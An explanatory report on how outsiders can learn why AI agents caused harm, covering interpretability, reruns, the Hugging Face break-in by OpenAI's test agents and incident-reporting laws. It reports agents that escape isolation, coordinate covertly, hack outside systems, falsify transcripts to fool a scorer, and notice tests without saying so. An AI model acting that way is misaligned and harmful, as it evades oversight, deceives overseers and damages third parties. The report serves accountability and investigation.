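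Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes one of the more direct methods. It uses three copies of a model. The first is the model under study and stays unchanged. The researchers train the second to describe one of the first copy's activations in ordinary English, and the third to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the better the description scores.

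Descriptions of a model's internals can reveal things the model never writes. In a test of whether Claude would do something destructive while coding, such as deleting important files, 16 percent of the time the descriptions showed signs that the model was treating the task as a test, although its text never said so. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the figure was 26 percent. In ordinary use, among customers who had agreed to share their data, it was below 1 percent.

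Anthropic also gave the method to an automated or human auditor whose job was to find a motive that researchers had deliberately trained into a small model.

The auditor succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time, compared with less than 3 percent using other tools. That is progress, but the auditor still usually failed, even though the model had a single motive planted for it to find.

The bigger problem in the case of one cancelled policy is that the descriptions can be false. One description referred to the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. A reader can catch this kind of error by checking the transcript, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes across many descriptions and try to confirm them by other means, but the cyclist's expert needs to know about one moment in one run. The method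 also takes too much computation to apply to every word of a long transcript.

Activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, have a similar weakness. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends them for open-ended questions, such as why a model changed course, but concedes they still often hallucinate. Asking the same question several times gives some idea of how uncertain the answer is.

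*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) warns more generally that several common interpretability methods can produce plausible explanations of networks that have random weights and so have learned nothing. The title refers to a brain-scanning study that appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. An expert who explains the insurance agent should have to show that her method doesn't produce an equally good explanation of a random network.

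Researchers disagree about how fully AI models can be understood. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the AI company Goodfire, argued that models may be much easier to understand than most people assume. His main example was a part of an old image-recognition model that responded to both cars and cats, apparently because of a V shape they share. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

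Two leading interpretability teams have set less ambitious goals. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering towards practical problems, as Smith and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025. A year later, Lindsey described a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because the company increasingly needs to investigate incidents. Interpretability methods can already give an investigator a lead, but they can't yet give a complete and reliable account of why a large model took a particular action.

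### Running it again

An investigator can also learn about causes without reading the model's activations, by changing the input and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as Järviniemi and colleagues did. One rerun isn't enough, because a language model usually picks each fragment of text partly at random and can act differently on the same input. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, so someone who looked at one run at random would have had about a four in five chance of seeing nothing wrong.

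Detecting rare faults takes many more reruns. If a fault appears with probability p in each run, the chance of missing it in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose the insurance agent wrongly cancels a policy in one of every 200 similar requests. A hundred reruns would miss the fault about 61 percent of the time, and the vendor would need about 600 reruns to reduce that to 5 percent.

With enough reruns, though, the expert can test a specific cause. Say she runs the case 200 times with the March note about leaving and 200 times without it, and the agent cancels the policy 24 times with the note and once without. The share of cancellations that the note accounts for is

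**(24 − 1) / 24 ≈ 96%**

A claimant can't prove what caused her particular cancellation. But civil courts generally require only that a claim be more likely true than not, so she may have enough evidence without understanding the agent's computation. In some cases, then, technical opacity could do her case very little harm, provided that the companies let her expert experiment on the agent.

Several things could stop her:

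- The agent might behave differently because it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of their reruns because it showed too much awareness of being in a simulation for them to trust the results.
- The model may have changed. Young fixed the settings that control randomness and still got a different result for DeepSeek-R1 from the one in 2025, possibly because the company serving the model had updated it. A lawsuit can also outlast a model's time on sale. If the developer keeps a copy, it can still run the old version for an investigator. If it has deleted the model, nobody can.
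- The agent's software may have overwritten the evidence. When a run gets long, many systems replace the earlier steps with a summary, the same process that AISI used for its experiment. AISI also had the original transcript. A vendor that saves only the summary loses whatever the summary left out, and an agent that updates its memory may lose the March note too.

The amount of text is less of a problem for the cyclist, whose case involves one short conversation, than for anyone looking for a pattern. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that after Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed a group that contained another incident. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged. No team of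 people could have read that many, so the investigators had to rely on another model's reading. Such investigations can also be expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that the evaluator used roughly $400,000 of API credits on the Hugging Face break-in, after starting with an incomplete set of transcripts.

### Would releasing everything help?

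A gap in an explanation is commercial to the extent that the injured person and his expert could fill it if the company released everything it holds. The rest of the gap is technical.

In this test, "the company" has to mean the vendor, the insurer and the developer together, since each alone could truthfully say it has nothing more to give. "Everything" should include supervised use of the model, because many of the best answers come from running it.

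| Record | Would the cyclist learn more? | What would he still not know? | Type of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes. He could see whether the insurer told the agent to treat a sale as a cancellation | Whether that instruction caused this cancellation, although reruns could help | Mostly commercial |
| Agent memory | Yes, if anyone saved the version that the agent read | Everything about the note, if the agent overwrote the only copy | Commercial if saved, technical if lost |
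| Tool calls and results | Yes. They would show what the agent looked up and what it changed | Why it chose that change | Commercial |
| Chain of thought | Yes. He could read reasons that the reply left out | Whether those reasons produced the action | Commercial, with a technical remainder |
| Internal activations | A little. An expert might get a lead to check by other means | How the computation led to the cancellation | Mostly technical |

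If a company routinely deletes records it has withheld, even full access may no longer explain an accident. An investigator should therefore ask whether full access would have explained it on the day it happened, and whether it would today. If the answers differ, someone lost or deleted evidence in between, and the investigator should find out why.

### When a trace misleads

A developer could reply that a misleading explanation is worse than none, so withholding the chain of thought helps the cyclist. If the chain of thought contained the false line "the customer has asked to end her cover", the cyclist might believe it and blame the customer.

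Both people and machines have trouble seeing through a plausible account. Järviniemi and colleagues write that in one of Anthropic's own incidents, the company's monitoring system would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified.

But AISI needed the rest of the record and the ability to rerun the model to discover that Mythos 5's stated reasons were unreliable. In the insurance case, the customer's message is in the same trace as the false line and contradicts it. Courts often hear from mistaken and dishonest witnesses, and they check that testimony against other evidence.

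The developer's argument is much stronger against releasing only the reasoning. A cyclist who received only a summary of the chain of thought, without the customer's message or the lookup result, could not notice the mistake.

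## What was disclosed after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack software. Agents that it meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. They got into private databases and code. METR, an independent evaluator, later investigated and found that about 1,200 agents had used a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Nearly all of them ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

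If outsiders can ever find out why an agent did harm, they had a good chance after the attack on Hugging Face. Unlike the cyclist in the insurance case, who has no logs or leverage, Hugging Face had its own records, and fifteen state attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) soon wrote to OpenAI about the attack.

### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face was also a third party, but the attack took place on its servers, so it could reconstruct much of what the agents did there. It published a technical timeline, which METR used alongside OpenAI's for some details of the intrusion. According to California's later description of OpenAI's account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face reported the attack days later.

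Server logs can show which account requested which file and when, but not why. METR found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer would mark their hacking tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as instructed. The evidence of this motive was at OpenAI, and someone with only Hugging Face's logs would more likely have suspected thieves trying to steal customer data.

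### What OpenAI chose to publish

OpenAI announced the incident in a blog post in July. In an August talk at Black Hat, a security conference, it disclosed that agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May and had compromised OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI* quotes a spokesperson promising a technical report for the authorities and the public. OpenAI published its report on 26 August.

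OpenAI later disclosed more victims. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that on 30 September the company said it had notified 100 outside organisations. Its models had bypassed these organisations' security controls, or had disrupted or otherwise harmed their services.

Some of these disclosures were embarrassing, and outsiders would have struggled to discover them. For example, nobody outside OpenAI could have seen the message boards in May. But OpenAI chose what to include in its accounts, and readers had no transcripts to check them against.

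### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI let outsiders check some of the evidence. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee, although OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis. They couldn't search the company's systems, but they could ask for data. They also questioned nine of its researchers in some depth.

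METR agreed to these terms:

- The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI set the dates. It said that an agent had first gained administrator access to an internal system on the first of them, and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face had taken place on the second. METR's own analysis supported the end date, but the terms didn't allow it to check the start date.
- The investigators would answer seven questions, about the models, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour.
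- They would not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the breach, or how well the company was investigating and fixing the problem.
- They could describe the terms in general, but OpenAI could redact anything else that wasn't already public.

On the first visit, OpenAI gave the investigators about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more when they asked for a broader set. These contained the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion.

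On the second visit, METR tested how complete the set of transcripts was. It took 15 messages about the attack from a random sample and looked in the set for the agents that wrote them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of the agents' activity. It then invited the investigators back and gave them nearly 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simpler search, some of which they already had. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

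The extra data changed the findings. The investigators learned only on their third visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts. If they had accepted the first 285, their findings would have been badly incomplete, even though their access would have looked generous. An injured person's expert would need to know how to run such a test, and would need the company to hand over more data after a bad result.

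### What the agents wrote

In their raw reasoning, the agents often wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, which their actions alone couldn't have shown. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one reasoned. "We should continue." Another recognised the activity as malicious and refused to join. METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

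These are only the reasons the agents wrote down, and Mythos 5's written reasons proved a poor guide to its behaviour when researchers reran it. METR couldn't run the same test on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. So METR could report what the agents wrote before they attacked, but not whether different beliefs would have stopped them.

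### What OpenAI removed

The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. For the public version, OpenAI limited the quotations to thirty "for IP reasons" (intellectual property). METR paraphrased others and marked where it wasn't sure what the original meant. It left out at least one passage because a paraphrase would have sounded more certain than METR was. In that passage, an agent considered whether a way of falsifying transcripts would fool the scorer.

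OpenAI also removed figures on transcript lengths and the agents' budgets, some background on how it had trained and used the research model, and part of one agent's name. The public report calls that agent PHASEONE[big], apparently because the full name revealed the size of its budget.

METR states that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. OpenAI had an understandable reason to keep the full transcripts private, since many ran to millions of tokens and a competitor could learn a lot from a thousand of them. The danger in publishing about seventy more short quotations is harder to see, since they would hardly be enough to train a rival's model. They might have revealed something about how OpenAI trains its models, but only people who have read them can judge that.

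### What was missing or unreliable

The investigators' records would have been incomplete even if OpenAI had let them publish everything. Some of the agents' activity was lost when their software environments reset, and some transcripts ended early. On the third visit, METR tried to trace 100 random messages to the agents that wrote them and found the exact action for 93. It estimates that the transcripts capture slightly over 90 percent of the activity on the message board. Agents also communicated in other places, though probably much less.

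The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent had happened to see the real time. When they tested the method on actions whose times they knew, half the estimates were within about 12 seconds, but the worst was off by about nine hours. An error that large could matter in court if the question were whether an agent acted before or after a warning.

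At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent of the total, contained falsified entries, in which the log didn't show what a command had done. As far as METR could tell from their reasoning, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. They mistakenly assumed that the scorer read transcripts. Every falsification METR found was a small and obvious test, but it might well have missed a subtle one.

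Three people couldn't read 1,300 long transcripts in six days, so they gave most of the work to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that had powered about 5 percent of the attackers. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case it didn't make clear that an agent's description of malicious code was deceptive. METR noticed no lies in Sol's analysis, but wasn't confident that it would have caught them.

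*California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that evaluators have told Congress that many leading AI companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them.

The table sorts these gaps by whether full access to OpenAI's files could have filled them. A gap is a matter of scope if the agreement did not cover the subject.

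| Gap in the public account | Immediate cause | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Raw reasoning quotations cut from over 100 to thirty | OpenAI's limit, for IP reasons | Commercial |
| Agents' budgets, transcript lengths and how OpenAI trained the research model | OpenAI redacted them for IP reasons | Commercial |
| Events before 26 June and after 13 July | OpenAI set the dates | Scope |
| Safeguards, similar incidents and the origins of the behaviour in training | The agreement left them out | Scope |
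| Just under 10 percent of message board activity | Resets and transcripts that ended early | Technical |
| Times of individual actions | OpenAI said it couldn't rebuild them in the time available | Mostly technical, partly cost |
| Falsified entries in about 7 percent of transcripts | Agents tampered with the record | Technical |
| Possible errors in the analysis | Unreliable AI agents did most of the reading | Technical |
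| Whether the agents' stated reasons caused the attack | OpenAI had locked away the main model | Unclear |

The missing times are hard to classify. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 actions when METR wanted to check its estimates, so it had evidently recorded some of the times and might have recovered more if it had spent longer looking. The last row is even harder to classify. The model still exists, so the obstacle isn't technical, but locking up a model that has just attacked another company is a sensible precaution whether or not it also serves OpenAI's commercial interests.

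### An investigation by invitation

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and praised OpenAI's researchers for answering questions at a busy time and for sharing more data when asked. No court had ordered OpenAI to admit the investigators, who arrived sixteen days after the attack ended, while the company was still working out what had happened. They read raw reasoning that OpenAI doesn't show even to paying customers.

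METR wrote in a footnote that it had been aware throughout that its work might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after future incidents. This affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction. METR stands by its substantive conclusions, but readers can't tell which sentences would have been blunter if it had not needed to be invited again. OpenAI commented on several drafts, and in response METR corrected errors and changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

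The narrow scope is a more serious weakness. METR had recently published a description of what an inquiry after an incident like this could cover, but its agreement with OpenAI left out three of those topics: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The agreement also left out OpenAI's safeguards. California's later lawsuit is largely about those safeguards and whether there was a wider pattern, and a company worried about liability would have wanted to exclude both.

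That is suggestive, but it may have more innocent explanations. METR specialises in how AI agents behave, six days was little time to answer even seven questions, and a review of OpenAI's security might have needed different experts. The agreement was also better for Hugging Face and the public than no investigation.

Duball reports that by early October OpenAI had fired three safety employees whom it accused of sharing confidential information with independent evaluators. One of the three confirmed having been OpenAI's contact for METR and Redwood during the reviews of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI said that the employees had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three accused the company of putting corporate interests ahead of safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Whoever is right,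 the firings give employees who handle future outside inquiries a reason to share less.

### What Alabama demanded

State attorneys general can use subpoenas to obtain records without a company's consent. MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026) reports that in early August, fifteen of them told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the intrusion. Their letter, led by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), describes a single agent that escaped from its test and spent several days hacking. METR soon reported that about 700 agents had taken part. The lawyers may have been simplifying, but the discrepancy suggests that the states knew little about the intrusion when they began.

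Alabama followed with a subpoena later that month. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* contains sixteen requests, including:

- all documents on the intrusion and on the tests that led to it
- all materials on the unreleased model
- records of OpenAI's safety measures, and of how it discovered the attack
- records of any other incident in which its models or agents broke into a system or used other people's credentials
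- enough documents to work out what damage anyone had suffered
- the name of every employee who had raised a concern about the safety of model testing, with the related documents

The first request alone is broad enough to cover the full transcripts and METR's private report, including its roughly 100 quotations. The instructions forbid OpenAI from redacting anything in the documents except legally privileged material. If OpenAI has destroyed a relevant record, it must say who destroyed it, when and why. The request for employees' names could lead investigators to useful witnesses, but it may also make staff more careful about putting their concerns in writing.

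The drafters specified that they meant the version of OpenAI's blog post online on 6 August. According to The Next Web, lawyers do that "when they expect a page to change".

In mid-September, Katherine Robertson, the Alabama attorney general's chief counsel, said that the state "certainly hadn't received everything that we sought" in its subpoena (Knowles, 2026, *Katherine Robertson*). She didn't say that OpenAI had refused, and companies often produce large sets of records in stages. Robertson said that before deciding whether to take further action, the state wanted to know what had happened, why, and how OpenAI planned to fix it.

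### California's allegations and OpenAI's reply

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, announced a subpoena at the start of October and sued on 16 November. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI thwarted the state's inquiry. According to the state, the company answered its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and several dozen partly blacked-out messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. The state also alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, whether or not the law required it to report them.

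California's complaint says OpenAI told Attorney General Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of "80 known incidents". The figure doesn't show how serious each incident was. It also can't be compared directly with OpenAI's 100 notices, because a single incident may have affected several organisations.

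No court has yet ruled on any of this. METR's findings support parts of California's account but don't settle its main accusation, that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped from their testing environment in the weeks before the attack. METR's chronology, based partly on what OpenAI told it, records that the agents caused an outage in an internal system on 4 July. OpenAI began a security investigation the next day and paused some tests, then allowed experiments to restart on 7 July. So OpenAI knew that something had gone wrong inside its own systems, but METR wasn't allowed to judge whether the company's response was good enough.

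That chronology could help California and the others suing OpenAI. A public-interest law nonprofit had already sued the company in September over the same attack, claiming that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports. A company that gives outsiders a detailed timeline after an accident may later see it used in a complaint, the risk that the insurance vendor feared.

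The fines California wants may be small. The state is asking for up to $2,500 per violation from each defendant, repayment of people's losses, and an order to stop the practices. If a court found that the two OpenAI entities named in the suit each committed one violation in each of 80 incidents, the fines would total at most $400,000, roughly the value of the API credits used in METR's analysis. A court could count the violations differently, and an order changing how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more to the company than the fine.

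In a statement quoted by Smalley (2026), in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*, OpenAI described its response as "extensive and transparent", citing its technical report, a separate independent report, its notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards. It also said that it had dealt constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to, and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab had identified. OpenAI did not dispute the figure of 80 in the quoted statement. It said it had "commissioned" the independent report, an odd word if it meant METR's, since METR took no payment.

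The timing gives OpenAI some defence. Bonta sued less than seven weeks after announcing the October subpoena, and a company could easily need longer to review millions of pages of transcripts, particularly if they contain other organisations' stolen data. But OpenAI had already counted 80 incidents, and listing them wouldn't take long.

OpenAI's and California's accounts could both be largely true. OpenAI's reply relies heavily on what it published about Hugging Face, while California's strongest complaint is about the other incidents, which METR had agreed not to investigate.

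## What incident reports and databases reveal

Unlike the attack on Hugging Face, most accidents involving AI never attract outside investigators or a state attorney general. The best hope of a public record for these accidents is a law requiring the company to report them to a regulator, whether or not anyone sues.

Carmakers have been under such a rule longer than AI developers have. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles. Driving software is very different from an insurer's chat agent, but its maker holds the logs in much the same way. Five years of these reports show which details reach the public.

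### From the crash to the spreadsheet

The order covers automated driving systems and driver assistance. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving, at least in some places. Driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver stays responsible. Tesla sells driver assistance under the names Autopilot and Full Self-Driving.

A report can lose detail at each of five stages:

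1. The company hears about the crash. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), its deadline runs from the moment it receives an allegation from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it hasn't checked the facts. Some cars report crashes to their maker automatically, but other makers may depend on the owner to tell them. A letter on Tesla from Senator Markey's office warns that a very severe crash can destroy the equipment that sends the data, so the worst crashes may go missing.
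2. The company fills in a form. It enters facts such as the damage, the injuries and whether the system was on, lists the data it has, and writes a short narrative. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* estimates that this takes two hours, including 20 minutes of a lawyer's time. The video and logs stay with the company.
3. The company marks anything it considers confidential business information, the label under which it asks a US agency not to publish what it has submitted. The order allows this for only three fields: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its makers designed it for, and the narrative. In the narrative, the company must put brackets around the specific words it wants to hide.
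4. NHTSA reads the full version and can ask for more. In a review of Autopilot crashes, NHTSA investigators worked from video and data logs as well as Tesla's narratives. Before publishing a report, the agency removes personal details, such as the day of the crash and part of the vehicle's identification number.
5. NHTSA publishes the reports in a spreadsheet, which it updates monthly. In place of the bracketed words, readers see a label saying that the text "may contain" confidential business information, as NHTSA explains in its guide to the data.

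According to NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency withholds text in a crash report as soon as a company claims the text is confidential. It keeps the text secret until its chief counsel decides whether the claim is valid.

Companies can withhold material from later investigations more completely. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Information Request* (2021) records that Tesla claimed confidentiality for its entire response to one investigation, so there is no public version. The agency also cannot give state governments information that companies claim is confidential, according to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

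### Four reporting laws

California, New York and the European Union have written incident-reporting rules specifically for AI. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to companies that develop the most capable models. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act applies to providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants.

| | US crash order | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
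|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A crash within 30 seconds of the system being on, if it kills someone, puts someone in hospital, sets off an airbag or hits a pedestrian or cyclist; self-driving cars must also report towed vehicles and some minor damage | A "critical safety incident" | A "critical safety incident", with the same definition | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
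| Deadline | Five days; the following month for minor crashes | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread breaches or infrastructure failures |
| Required contents | A standard form and a narrative | The date, a short description and why the incident qualifies | Little more than the date and a short description | No detailed list, but the provider must investigate and assess the risk |
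| What the injured person receives | Nothing directly, but anyone can search the spreadsheet | Nothing; the state will publish anonymised totals from 2027 | Nothing directly | Nothing directly |
| Status in December 2026 | In force until April 2028; NHTSA plans to make it a permanent regulation | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In force since August 2026, but most high-risk rules start in December 2027 or August 2028 |

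The crash order has by far the lowest threshold. Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the episode shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Illinois's SB 315 uses the same definition.

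Arnold and Llerena doubt that even the attack on Hugging Face meets this definition. They object that nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or what the episode means for future risk, until someone has investigated. A report is meant to start that investigation, so it makes little sense to require the answers first.

Pustozerova and colleagues note that Europe's rule, Article 73, doesn't require a company to report that someone has taken control of its agent unless the attack causes serious damage. The rule probably also has little practical effect for now, because the high-risk rules have been delayed.

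Once those rules apply, the AI Act could help investigators in two ways. Companies will have to keep a high-risk system's logs for at least six months, whereas developers typically keep API data for 30 days. Pustozerova and colleagues warn, though, that the Act doesn't explicitly require the logs to record tool calls or changes to memory. Article 73 also requires a provider to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the incident's cause.

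None of the four laws would cover the cancelled car policy. No driving system was involved, a wrongly cancelled policy doesn't fit any of the state laws' categories, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing life and health insurance but not running a car insurer's customer service. If the vendor discovered that its agent had cancelled twenty policies, these laws wouldn't require it to tell anyone.

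### Seventeen robotaxi crashes

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. For most of the following year, it marked the whole narrative of every robotaxi crash as confidential. *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*, an article on the electric vehicle news site Electrek, reports that no other operator of self-driving cars did this. Waymo, Zoox and the rest published detailed accounts.

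In March 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep confidential the extra material the agency had requested on eight crashes. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026) says that releasing the documents would cause "substantial competitive harm" because they reveal how its software works, what data its cars capture and send, and how the company investigates incidents. The request does not concern the narratives in the spreadsheet. A list of everything a car records could plausibly help a competitor, but the claim of harm would be much harder to defend for a sentence saying that a truck drove into the back of a stopped Tesla.

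In May 2026 Tesla filed new versions of its robotaxi reports with the narratives visible. Sorted by cause, the 17 crashes in Electrek's list look like this:

| What the narrative describes | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla, which was standing still in six of the eight cases | 8 |
| The driving system hit an object or a parked truck | 5 |
| A remote operator drove the car into a fence or a barricade | 2 |
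| A dog ran into the road | 1 |
| The car hit a kerb after a puncture | 1 |

The two crashes under remote operators show how much the missing text mattered. In July 2025 a robotaxi stopped at the side of a street and wouldn't move. The safety monitor on board asked for help, and a remote operator took control, drove up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026 another operator drove a car into a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that remote staff at other companies typically advise the driving software rather than drive the cars.

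The operator, or the way Tesla had set up the remote controls, was more likely at fault in the July crash than the software. But without the narrative, the report described a car that had hit a fixed object with its driving system engaged, and a reader would naturally have blamed the software. Someone hurt in the crash would have needed to know the likely cause before deciding whose mistake to investigate.

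Most of what Tesla had hidden was harmless or even flattering. Electrek (2026) concluded in July that publishing the narratives had made the company's safety record look better. Tesla was still leaving them visible at that point, including one about another crash that happened while a remote operator was in control.

Verrecchia's model of disclosure offers one reason a company would withhold even fairly good news, which is that publishing it is costly. But Tesla used the same wording on every report, which could also result from a blanket policy that nobody reconsidered for each crash. The published record doesn't show whether Tesla calculated carefully or acted out of habit.

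### Driver assistance

Tesla was not as open about its driver-assistance crashes, which were far more numerous. In October 2026, Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* reported nearly 4,000 of them, about 85 percent of all such reports in the industry. Tesla had redacted 99.9 percent of the crash narratives, while General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota had redacted almost none of theirs.

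Counts of Tesla's robotaxi crashes differ by source and need some care. Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026) gives 14 in mid-February, while Electrek's list has 15 up to the end of January. A late January report could account for the difference. Torque News, a smaller outlet, counted 18 reports. NHTSA warns that its data can include several reports on one crash, so those 18 reports could plausibly cover 17 separate crashes.

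The driver-assistance figures are harder to reconcile. NHTSA expects about 3,700 new reports a year from all carmakers and says this matches what it has been receiving. If nearly 4,000 reports are 85 percent of the total, the whole industry has filed about 4,700 since 2021, which would take only 15 months at NHTSA's rate. Either reporting has risen sharply or the two figures count different things. Electrek also dates Tesla's redactions from 2019, two years before the order existed, perhaps because it sorts crashes by the date they happened. NHTSA publishes no redaction rate to compare with Electrek's. Still, the contrast between Tesla and its competitors is too large for errors of this size to change it.

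Some of Tesla's competitors publish their crash narratives and stay in business, which weakens any claim that the narratives are too valuable to reveal. This doesn't show that Tesla's cars are more dangerous. NHTSA collects no mileage figures under its crash-reporting order, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports. Tesla's cars also send back more data than many others, so Tesla learns of crashes that another carmaker might never hear about. A carmaker that knows only what a customer told it has less to reveal in a narrative than one with video and detailed logs, so the competitors may have given up less by publishing.

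Liability would explain why Tesla treats its two services differently. The robotaxi crashes were few and mostly minor, whereas driver-assistance crashes include deaths, and in many of them Tesla and the driver have opposite interests in what the narrative contains. A damaging record also costs a company more when it could affect many claims, as the vendor's sums in the insurance case showed. But Tesla hasn't explained the difference, and it may simply have given in to criticism of its robotaxis first, so the contrast doesn't prove why it redacts.

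The company was also late in reporting crashes, as well as secretive about them. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla that October, says the agency had opened an audit of the company's reporting and had found numerous reports filed several months or more after the crashes.

### What a redacted report can still tell a family

Electrek has been matching Tesla's redacted reports to fatal crashes covered in local news. It converts the time in the report to local time, compares the city, vehicle and outcome, and checks that no other crash that month fits. By mid-October it had matched nine.

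A car killed a 55-year-old motorcyclist at an intersection in Moraine, Ohio. News reports called the car a sedan and did not mention Tesla. The matching incident report describes a Model X with driver assistance engaged and lists the video and vehicle data that Tesla holds.

This doesn't show that the software caused his death. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the previous 30 seconds, so the driver may already have taken over. The match is also Electrek's inference. But if it is right, the motorcyclist's family now know which company to ask, and that it has video. The cyclist in the insurance case doesn't know which developer's model cancelled the policy or what records survive.

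The form could be even more useful if families received it directly. The families in Electrek's investigation had to rely on a journalist comparing spreadsheets with news stories, sometimes long after the crash. If they had received a copy in the first week, a lawyer could have asked Tesla then to preserve the video.

### Databases built from public accounts

Several projects collect accounts of AI failures from any public source. The AI Incident Database groups reports of the same event into one record. Its entry on a Tesla's fatal crash into a parked fire truck in Indiana includes *ODI Resume* (2021), a document from NHTSA's Autopilot investigation. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that groups news stories about AI incidents and about hazards that haven't yet hurt anyone.

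These databases make failures easier to find, but they depend on what companies, regulators and journalists have already published. If Tesla blacks out a narrative in NHTSA's spreadsheet and no journalist discovers what happened, those details will be missing from the databases too.

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) searched 17 kinds of source to build *The Agent Incident Registry*, a collection specifically for AI agents. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and early September 2026. Each record needs a public source and a supporting quotation.

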